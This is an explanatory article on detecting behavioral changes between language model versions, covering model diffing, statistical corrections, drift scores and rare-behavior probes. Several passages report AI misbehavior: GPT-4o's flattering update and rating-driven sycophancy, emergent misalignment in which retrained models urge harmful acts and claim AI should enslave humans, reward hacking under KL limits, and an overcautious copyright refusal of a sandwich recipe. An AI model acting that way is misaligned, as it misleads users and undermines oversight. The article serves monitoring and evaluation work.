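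The system can also miss important differences. In an earlier study, 200 people compared answers from GPT-3.5 with human answers, which produced a list of ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the model proposing the scales had the same weakness. They also warn that a second run can produce different scales.

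Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, developed the idea further. Applied to the shop, their procedure would go like this:

1. Both assistants answer the same prompts.
2. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, for example "Model B suggests buying elsewhere."
3. A program replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, embeds the descriptions and groups the similar ones. Without the names, "Model A is longer" and "Model B is longer" end up in the same group.
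4. The language model summarizes each group as one hypothesis, such as "suggests buying elsewhere".
5. The program checks which assistant the original descriptions named. If at least 65% of them named the same one, it attributes the behavior to that assistant. Otherwise it discards the group.
6. An LLM judge tests each hypothesis on new pairs of answers, without knowing which assistant is supposed to show the behavior.

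### Labeling answers with a reader model

Having a language model describe every pair of answers is expensive, and the descriptions may leave out small details. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that checks every answer for thousands of properties at once.

When a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. This restriction makes many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as a mention of dogs.

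Jiang and colleagues pass the answers of both systems through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose autoencoder has 65,536 features. This requires no access to the systems that wrote the answers, so it works for a rented model. For each feature, a program counts the share of answers in which the feature is active at least once. If a feature for apologies is active in 15% of the old assistant's answers and 25% of the new one's, the difference is 10 percentage points. A language model relabels the 200 features with the largest differences, using examples of text that does and doesn't activate them, and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses for a judge to check.

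Jiang and colleagues compared Grok 4 with nine other leading models and found that it stood out most for clarifying ambiguous questions and inviting the user to continue. They also compared OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation acknowledged trade-offs more often than the last, and personalized offers of further help began with GPT-4.1. Producing hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as their method.

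### How often, and how reliably?

Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with the autoencoder than with language models alone. Kempf and colleagues compared improved versions of both methods and found them about equally good, partly because they measured success differently. They used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each pair of answers, the judge decides which answer shows the behavior more strongly, or that neither does. Two measures follow:

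frequency = pairs in which the judge picks an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the judge picks the predicted model's answer / pairs in which the judge picks an answer

Jiang and colleagues had used a single measure, the difference in how often the two models show a behavior. It equals the share of pairs where the judge's choice supports the hypothesis minus the share where the choice contradicts it, or frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

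Suppose the new assistant insults the customer in 10% of conversations and the old one never does. The frequency is 10%, the accuracy is 100%, and the merged score is 0.1. The merged score is also 0.1 if the judge finds one answer warmer in every pair and picks the new assistant's answer 55% of the time. With 500 pairs, the hypothesis about insults is right in all 50 cases where it applies. The hypothesis about warmth is right in 275 cases and wrong in 225. If the assistants were equally warm, it would still be right in 275 or more cases about once in 70 tries.

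The table lists some hypotheses that the language-model method produced in two of the experiments. One compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy trained on risky financial advice, and the other compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview.

| Changed model | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, retrained | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
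| Qwen, retrained | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen, retrained | Makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview | Uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The harmful advice has a merged score of 0.03, compared with 0.73 for the shorter answers, so a list sorted by that score would put the most serious finding last. A frequency of 3.4% means 17 pairs out of 500. A judge picking at random would choose the retrained model in all 17 about once in 131,000 tries. The frequency is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 5%.

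Kempf and colleagues checked some of the findings without a judge. The retrained Qwen's answers averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original. Only the language-model method reported this difference. In Gemini's answers, they confirmed two changes that had not been documented. The share containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

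The autoencoder's hypotheses often described the same changes at a lower level. For example, they described the Gemini preview's tables as more frequent use of the vertical bars and hyphens that mark them. The hypothesis about Qwen's harmful advice was worded more broadly, to include advice that "goes against common best practices", and the frequency was then 17.2% instead of 3.4%. An operator who reports a frequency should therefore give the exact wording that the judge used.

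### When the probe set doesn't trigger the change

A third experiment tested both methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods missed the intended change and instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and more repetition.

The model showed the assumption when Kempf and colleagues asked it questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. But another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal such an assumption. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of these prompts from both models, and the judges found the assumption in less than 7% of either model's answers. A larger search, with 513 suitable prompts, also found no significant difference between the models.

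The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two pieces of travel advice contained the words "especially for women", and the judge classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. But the main problem was that the prompts rarely brought out the behavior, which a better judge would not have solved. The shop's operator should therefore write some prompts designed to bring out changes that would matter to the shop, even if customers seldom send anything similar.

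### Tokens that become more likely everywhere

Operators with access to token probabilities can look for changes that don't yet appear in the answers. Kempf and colleagues tried this on the two versions of Gemini by finding the positions where the models' token probabilities differed most. They mostly found differences in formatting, such as whether a formula was enclosed in single or double dollar signs.

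In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) had more success by counting which tokens training makes more likely across many texts. At each position in a collection of ordinary web text, their program subtracts the original model's score for every token from the retrained model's score. It lists the tokens with the largest increases at each position, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. Training on documents about baking cakes may raise the score of "cake" even in a text about something else. The word may still be far too unlikely for the model to write, so comparing the two models' answers would not reveal the change.

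In models with deliberately hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method needs both models' scores for every token in the vocabulary, so it can't be used on a model available only through an API that doesn't return them. Both models must also split text into the same tokens. The method produces a list of words such as "cake" and "culinary", and someone still has to work out what the model does differently.

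### What comparing the models' internals adds

Researchers who have the weights of both models can compare their activations directly. One way is to train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary of features from both models' activations on the same text. A feature that helps reconstruct only one model's activations may point to a difference between the models.

Standard crosscoders favor shared features because these reduce the error for both models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserve part of the dictionary for features specific to each model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party.

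The researchers tested what this feature does by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature made it write propaganda, and subtracting the feature led to a more truthful answer. The same intervention had almost no effect on Llama.

Steering can show that a feature controls a behavior, whereas comparing answers only shows that the behavior differs. Steering can also reveal behavior that nobody was looking for. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Jiralerspong and Bricken found an unexpected feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

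Most of the features that appeared to belong to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. In tests on artificial data, reserving parts of the dictionary found more of the true differences but usually raised more false alarms. Results also varied between training runs with the same settings: all three runs found the Communist Party feature, but only two found a feature in Llama for claims of American superiority. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screening, followed by other tests.

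They suggest that model diffing could have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but nobody has tested this. Their own crosscoder performed poorly in preliminary comparisons of a model with a retrained copy of itself, and the GPT-4o update was probably closer to that case than to a comparison of Llama with Qwen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes one source of false alarms in such comparisons. Training can change the direction in which a model represents an existing concept, and current methods can't distinguish this change from a new feature.

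The preference for shared features also makes small changes easy to miss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and allows only the unshared features to predict it. On ten models with known changes, including false beliefs and harmful advice, this worked better than other methods based on autoencoders, but only as well as simpler methods that examine the differences in activations directly. It therefore isn't clear that the extra training is worthwhile.

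### Why the hypotheses need fresh prompts

All of these methods search through many possible differences, and some will appear by chance. Suppose the old and new assistants are identical, and a language model looks for 200 traits in 20 pairs of answers. For each trait, there is about a 4% chance that one assistant will show it more strongly in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, so about eight traits will look like clear differences. Testing them on the same 20 pairs would confirm all eight, because they were chosen using those pairs. On 20 new pairs, each would have only a 4% chance of looking as clear.

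*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* describes a procedure that uses one set of prompts to propose hypotheses and another to test them. As with the classifier two-sample test, all the answers to one prompt stay in the same set. To test a hypothesis, a second language model receives one answer at a time and estimates which model wrote it, using only the hypothesis as a guide.

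Fresh prompts are not enough if there are many hypotheses. With 135 false hypotheses and a 5% threshold, about seven would pass. Dividing the threshold among the hypotheses, as with the weekly tests, is called the Bonferroni correction, and it would reject many real differences. The procedure uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead, which aims to keep false findings to at most 5% of the reported ones on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in place i out of m a limit of

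5% × i / m

It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it.

The paper tested 135 hypotheses on each of three changed models. On average, 108 passed for a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, 41 for a model in which researchers had edited ten facts, and none for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits had inserted Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test with yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change in that model.

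The lack of findings for the Harry Potter model again depended on the prompts. On a different collection, which asks models to complete sentences about people, professions and beliefs, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed, and the model's completions had become vaguer and less accurate. Using other judges also lowered the average number of confirmed hypotheses per prompt collection for the model with edited facts, from 29 to 14 or 17.

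Testing many hypotheses also requires more answers. Suppose that 62% of the time, the judge would rate a random answer from the new model as more typical of it than a random answer from the old model. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, you need about 144 judged answers if you test one hypothesis, but about 412 if you test 135 with a Bonferroni correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction requires fewer answers if many of the differences are real.

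### A profile instead of a score

The operator can turn the confirmed differences into a behavioral profile, a table showing how often each behavior occurs in both systems. Each row should describe a single behavior. Hypotheses from model diffing often combine several, such as "apologizes, uses lists and offers fewer vouchers", and a judge might accept all three after seeing only the difference in lists.

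Suppose the operator has six hypotheses and sends 1,000 fresh prompts to both assistants. The p-values in this example come from an exact test on the prompts where only one assistant showed the behavior.

| Behavior | Old | New | Change in points (95% interval) | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a bulleted list | 12.0% | 31.0% | +19.0 (15.9 to 22.1) | below 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Offers a voucher | 10.0% | 7.0% | −3.0 (−4.6 to −1.4) | below 0.001 | 0.017 |
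| Gives the wrong return period | 0.4% | 1.6% | +1.2 (0.4 to 2.0) | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Asks the customer a question | 22.0% | 25.0% | +3.0 (0.5 to 5.5) | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Apologizes | 15.0% | 17.3% | +2.3 (0.2 to 4.4) | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Passes the customer to staff | 20.0% | 21.0% | +1.0 (−1.3 to 3.3) | 0.45 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the first five differences would count as real. The first four pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and only three pass the Bonferroni correction, which sets a p-value limit of 0.008 for every row. The 95% intervals aren't corrected, so the one for apologies excludes zero even though that difference doesn't pass.

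The largest change in the table is the increase in lists, which most customers won't mind. The increase in wrong return periods is one of the smallest changes, but it will probably cost the operator the most. If the operator will accept an increase of at most half a point in those errors, the new assistant fails, because the interval extends to 2 points. The operator can also use the profile to see what to fix.

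Operators may also want to compare profiles for different groups of prompts. If the update caused a statistically significant increase in errors on English prompts but not on Spanish ones, this alone wouldn't show that it affected English more, since there may have been fewer Spanish prompts. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tests the difference between models' changes directly, which avoids this mistake. In one case, a new prompt raised a measure of agreement with real survey answers by 0.080 for a GPT model and 0.014 for a Claude model. The 95% interval for the difference between the two increases included zero, so the result did not show that the prompt had affected the models differently.

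## What does a single drift score hide?

A single drift score can be accurate without showing whether the change was for the better, or whether it affected every customer slightly or a few customers badly. The shop's operator may still be tempted to use one in place of a behavioral profile, because a profile with dozens of rows is awkward to put on a dashboard.

### The same distance in opposite directions

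*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early and widely reported study of drift in commercial models. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks.

| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct answers | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
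| Counting "happy" numbers, defined by the squares of their digits | Correct answers | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey | Opinions given | 97.6% → 22.1% | up 2 points |
| Writing code | Code that works as delivered | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches | 1.2% → 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
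| US medical exam | Correct answers | 86.6% → 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles | Exact matches | up 2 points | up 2 points |

Chen and colleagues also recorded the mismatch, the share of prompts on which the two versions' final answers differed. This drift score doesn't show whether a model got better or worse. On the Wikipedia questions, it was above 80% for both models, although GPT-4 had improved by 36.6 points and GPT-3.5 had become almost 9 points worse.

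Adding a plus or minus sign to a drift score doesn't always show whether the model improved. Most people would consider it an improvement that GPT-4 answered fewer of the sensitive questions, because Chen and colleagues chose ones that a model shouldn't answer directly. Whether it should also stop giving opinions depends on the user. A researcher who uses the model to simulate survey respondents would find the June version nearly useless. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

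### Changed answers or lost ability?

Many readers nevertheless took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. In its first version, every number in the primality test was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this interpretation confused capability with behavior. A model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. If every correct answer is "prime", a model that merely switches its usual guess from "prime" to "composite" will seem to have lost all its ability.

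Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing. In one answer, the March version listed every divisor it would have to check, then declared the number prime without doing any division.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to a revised version of their paper, which cites the critique and gives the figures in the table. The June version called about 99% of all the numbers composite, so a fixed guess would explain its 51.1%. The March version's 84.0% is harder to explain that way, because it implies that about 70% of its answers on composites were right. But these composites were random numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of such composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called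 those numbers composite and all others prime would do almost as well. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, so the last digit was no help on theirs. The March version may therefore have had little ability to identify primes in the first place.

No one disputes that GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When Chen and colleagues didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the larger fall with the reasoning prompt accompanied the June version's failure to follow that instruction.

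The code test raised the same problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues then removed the extra text and ran the programs again, the share that passed now rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. A post quoted in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the same result, with 26 of 50 programs passing in March and 35 in June.

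Chen and colleagues still call the formatting a problem because the prompt asked for code only. They are right for a company whose software runs the model's output directly, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes break products. Zou said in Fortune (2023) that the paper's main message was that drift happens and needs continuous monitoring. The evidence supports that message much better than it supports a loss of ability. "Down 42 points" and "up 18 points" both accurately describe how the code changed, but a single score can report only one of them.

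### Changes that cancel

The prime-number example also shows how an accuracy score can miss a large change. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always answers "prime" and one that always answers "composite" both score 50%, even though they disagree about every number.

Averaging over tasks can also hide large changes. GPT-4's score fell by 42 points on code and rose by 36.6 points on the Wikipedia questions, so the average only fell from 26.6% to 23.9%. A dashboard with only that average would show a slight decline, even though a coding product built on GPT-4 might have stopped working and a product that answers questions from Wikipedia might have started working.

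On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, while its accuracy fell by only 4.2 points because some gains offset the losses. At most 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% went from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 changed 27.9% of its answers but lost only 0.8 points of accuracy. Measuring the distance for each prompt before averaging keeps opposite changes from canceling out, but a distance doesn't show whether an answer got better or worse. It's better to report the gains and losses separately.

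### High averages and unreliable answers

Suppose the assistant's error rate rises from 2% to 3%. Every question may have become slightly more likely to get a wrong answer, or one question in a hundred may now get a wrong answer every time. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the second problem is much easier to fix and much worse for the customers who ask that question.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. They estimated how often a single answer was correct, and how often 16 answers, four to each variant in a family, were all correct.

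| Model | One answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between the first and last of these models is 6.6 points in the first column and 29.4 in the second. Some widening is inevitable, because a single wrong answer out of 16 fails a family. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time. The actual figure is higher because its errors were concentrated in about a dozen questions that it got wrong almost every time, while it got nearly all the others right every time.

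Very similar questions can have very different error rates. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three variants together produced 11 out of 324. An operator who tested only one of those three would have seen almost no problem.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which an operator might reduce to save money. With Gemini 4 Carbon on low effort instead of high, the share of families with all 16 answers right fell by 17.4 points. The fall was 42.4 points for mathematics and rule-following but only 3.1 for vision, so the overall figure describes neither. (All these failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong.)

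### What OpenAI's release tests measured

Sometimes the important change is in a property the score doesn't measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, is a clear public example. The release tests with good results covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but not sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update with a small share of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the model.

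The expert testers who had doubts were mostly worried about tone and style, and they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive numbers over the testers' impressions.

The numbers from the user trial were less independent of the model's training than they looked. The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone, and one of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. If they do, a trial that counts thumbs up will give a flattering model a better score partly for its flattery.

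A general drift score could at most have confirmed the change in tone that the experts had already noticed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns, even when the user trial looks good.

### Broad changes after narrow training

Flattery is a fairly predictable side effect of training a model on users' approval, but other side effects have little obvious connection to the training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told a bored user to look for expired medicines in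 the cabinet, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans.

Betley and colleagues first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in February 2025. On eight selected questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time and the original 0%. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. An operator who retrains a model on code and then tests it only on code would miss the effect. An operator who tests whether the model still refuses dangerous requests might miss it too, because these models usually refused them.

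*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect also varied between questions, and that the model's internal activations on a question before the training could help predict how it would answer afterwards.

Ordinary training data contains mostly good examples, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that good examples can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On the usual eight questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a piece of Python text, which resembles the insecure examples. Misalignment still appeared with that prompt when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. Earlier work that Betley and colleagues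 review had found emergent misalignment only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The retrained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, didn't change.

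Even under the right condition, an average can hide differences between questions. With the Python prompt, the average rate of misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on a question about what the model would wish for, misalignment sometimes fell as that share increased.

If one request in a hundred used the Python format, a 22.3% rate of bad answers on those requests would add about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. A probe set of 500 typical requests would then yield about one bad answer on average.

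### How many probes does a rare behavior need?

If a behavior occurs in a share r of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 500 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 5% | about 30,000 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the true rate when a test finds no cases. If the true rate were 0.6%, 500 answers would have a 5% chance of containing no cases. The upper 95% limit is therefore about 0.6%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. A shop whose assistant gave no abusive replies in this test could still see about 120 a year if it handles 20,000 questions annually.

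Showing that a rare behavior has become more common takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the 0.05 significance level, the operator needs about 23,500 answers from each assistant.

Whether a rare behavior matters also depends on how many people use the system. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, when it withdrew the flattering update, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, a behavior that occurs once in a million conversations would occur 500 times a week.

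### A small KL can allow great harm

Rare behaviors hardly affect a distance between whole distributions. Suppose the old assistant insults one customer in a million and the new one insults one in a thousand, and that their answers are otherwise the same. The KL divergence, the average log ratio of the two assistants' probabilities, is then

0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000001) + 0.999 × log(0.999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats

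when averaged over the new assistant's answers. By comparison, the slight preference between near-synonyms in the earlier example adds 5 nats over a 500-token answer. The harmless change would have more than 800 times the effect on the score.

Developers also use KL to limit how far a model moves during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the answers, and training tries to maximize the average score minus a penalty for KL from the original model. The reward model makes mistakes, and the penalty is meant to keep the trained model close to the kind of answers on which those mistakes are small.

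Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential function. For example, suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t² under the original model. One answer in a million then has a reward above 1,000. If training makes such answers a thousand times more common, the average reward rises by at least about 1, with a KL of only 0.006. The same gain requires even less KL if the answers are more extreme. The table compares this with a light-tailed case, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ.

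| Reward of the rare answers | New frequency | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model while being no more useful. A small KL divergence does limit the gain from errors when they are light-tailed.

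The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. The researchers searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They also note that training might not find low-KL solutions where these exist, so their result is a reason to doubt what a KL limit can guarantee, but not evidence that current models exploit it.

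Someone who monitors a finished model is concerned with harm rather than reward. If the model's worst acts are bad enough, expected harm can rise a lot even when the KL divergence from the baseline is tiny. This risk is greater for an agent that can delete a company's files than for a support assistant that can only write replies, because the agent's rare worst acts can do much more harm.

### Looking for the tail

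One remedy is to measure the tail directly. In the earlier example, every old reply had a toxicity score of 0.05 and 5% of the new ones scored 1. The overall average didn't change, but the average of the worst 1% of replies rose from 0.05 to 1.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies a similar idea to prompts. It estimates the probability that each prompt will trigger a certain behavior, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast how the model will behave on many more prompts. An average probability of 0.1% over 1,000 prompts could mean that every prompt has a 0.1% probability, or that one prompt triggers the behavior every time and the others never do. The highest probability is 0.1% in the first case and 100% in the second. The forecast relies on an assumption about how the tail of the distribution continues beyond the tested prompts, which the operator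 has to check against new data.

Reporting the worst segment is simpler. The operator divides the prompts by topic, language or type of customer, and reports the segment with the largest decline as well as the average. This would have exposed the effect of low effort on Gemini's mathematics. But with many segments, the worst one will usually look bad even if nothing has changed. If both assistants make errors on 5% of prompts, and the operator compares them on 20 segments of 100 prompts each, chance alone will typically raise the error rate in the worst segment by about 6 percentage points. The operator should confirm a segment's decline with new prompts before acting on it.

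Targeted probes bring out behaviors that ordinary requests seldom trigger. An operator who knows what the training data looked like can write prompts that resemble it, as Dubiński and colleagues did in their fishing trip example. The measured rates of a behavior apply only to those prompts, so the operator also needs to know how often customers send similar ones. A program can search for prompts that trigger a behavior, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that such a search may find cases too rare to come up in practice, or miss common ones because it covers the wrong kinds of prompts.

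People with access to both models' token scores can make rare behaviors more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate the effect of an update. At every token, a program computes

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

and samples the next token from the amplified scores. Suppose the update raised the chance that a reply begins with an insult from one in a million to one in 10,000, a factor of 100. With α = 1, the program applies that factor again, so about one reply in 100 begins with an insult.

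Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tried this on a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, one answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, and one in 30 with it. In another test, Goodfire amplified the difference 5% of the way through a training run. At that point the ordinary model had refused a harmful request in all 50,000 tries, but the amplified model complied once in 25 tries. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied once in 100 tries, so amplification had given an early warning.

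The method exaggerates these frequencies by design, and Goodfire recommends it for finding behaviors, not for measuring how common they are. The frequencies also depend on the LLM judge, which counted as harmful one answer that only advised waiting for the problems to pass instead of considering therapy. An operator without token scores has to rely on targeted probes and larger samples.

### When one number is enough

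A single number is enough if the decision depends only on that number. For example, each wrong return period costs the shop about $15, whichever customer receives it, so the yearly cost is proportional to the average error rate, however the errors are distributed. One score is also enough to trigger a fuller evaluation, because that decision depends only on whether something has changed. It can also rank similar changes, such as those in several compressed copies of one model, because these tend to differ more in size than in kind.

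A small total variation distance limits how much more common any behavior can have become, even one nobody has thought of. If the distance between the two assistants' whole answers, averaged over customers' requests, is 0.001, then no behavior's frequency can have risen by more than 0.1 percentage points. That limit is tight enough for bulleted lists, but it still allows a thousandfold increase in insults that used to reach one customer in a million. KL gives a looser guarantee, since the total variation can be as large as the square root of half the KL. A KL of 0.006 nats therefore rules out only increases of more than about 5.4 points. Both guarantees require the distance between complete answers, which an operator can rarely estimate this precisely without the token probabilities of both models. A small distance between embeddings or average behavior scores gives no such guarantee.

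## How can a change in what users ask look like a change in the model?

Even a well-chosen score can change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Suppose the shop's operator tracks the share of requests that the assistant refuses. It rose from 5.6% in March to 8.5% in April, after the AI company updated the model. The new assistant refuses a smaller share of each of the two kinds of request than the old one did. The overall share rose because a larger proportion of April's requests were of the kind that the assistant refuses more often, so the increase doesn't show that the update made the assistant less helpful.

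| Requests | Share in March | Refused in March | Share in April | Refused in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Hard | 20% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 5.6% | 100% | 8.5% |

The total rose because a larger share of the requests were hard. Users may now be finding answers to the simple ones on a new help page. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

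Let W(x) be the share of request x in the workload, the mix of requests that users actually send. Then

share of answer y in the logs = sum over all requests x of W(x) × P(y|x)

A change in either factor moves the total, and changes in both can cancel out. If hard requests had grown only to about 31% of the workload, the refusal rate would have stayed at 5.6% and hidden the improvement.

### How much of the rise comes from the mix?

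To separate the two causes, the operator can calculate how often the old assistant would have refused April's requests, which is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20%, or 11%. The change in the mix therefore raised the refusal rate by 5.4 points (from 5.6% to 11%), and the change in behavior lowered it by 2.5 points (from 11% to 8.5%). Together they make the observed rise of 2.9 points.

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 for comparing rates, such as death rates, between populations of different composition (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published versions based on linear regression in 1973. Kitagawa's version needs only the shares and rates in the table, so an operator can use it without keeping any conversations.

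The operator could equally well have asked how the new assistant would have handled March's requests. It would have refused 4.0% of them, which gives a different split.

| Reference | Mix | Behavior | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant with April's requests | +5.4 | −2.5 | |
| New assistant with March's requests | +4.5 | −1.6 | |
| Kitagawa's average of the two | +4.95 | −2.05 | |
| Kitagawa's three-part version | +5.4 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

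The splits differ because the assistant improved most on hard requests, and that improvement counts for more when hard requests are more common. The three-part version reports this overlap separately. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists five reference choices that researchers have used, including either group alone and the average.

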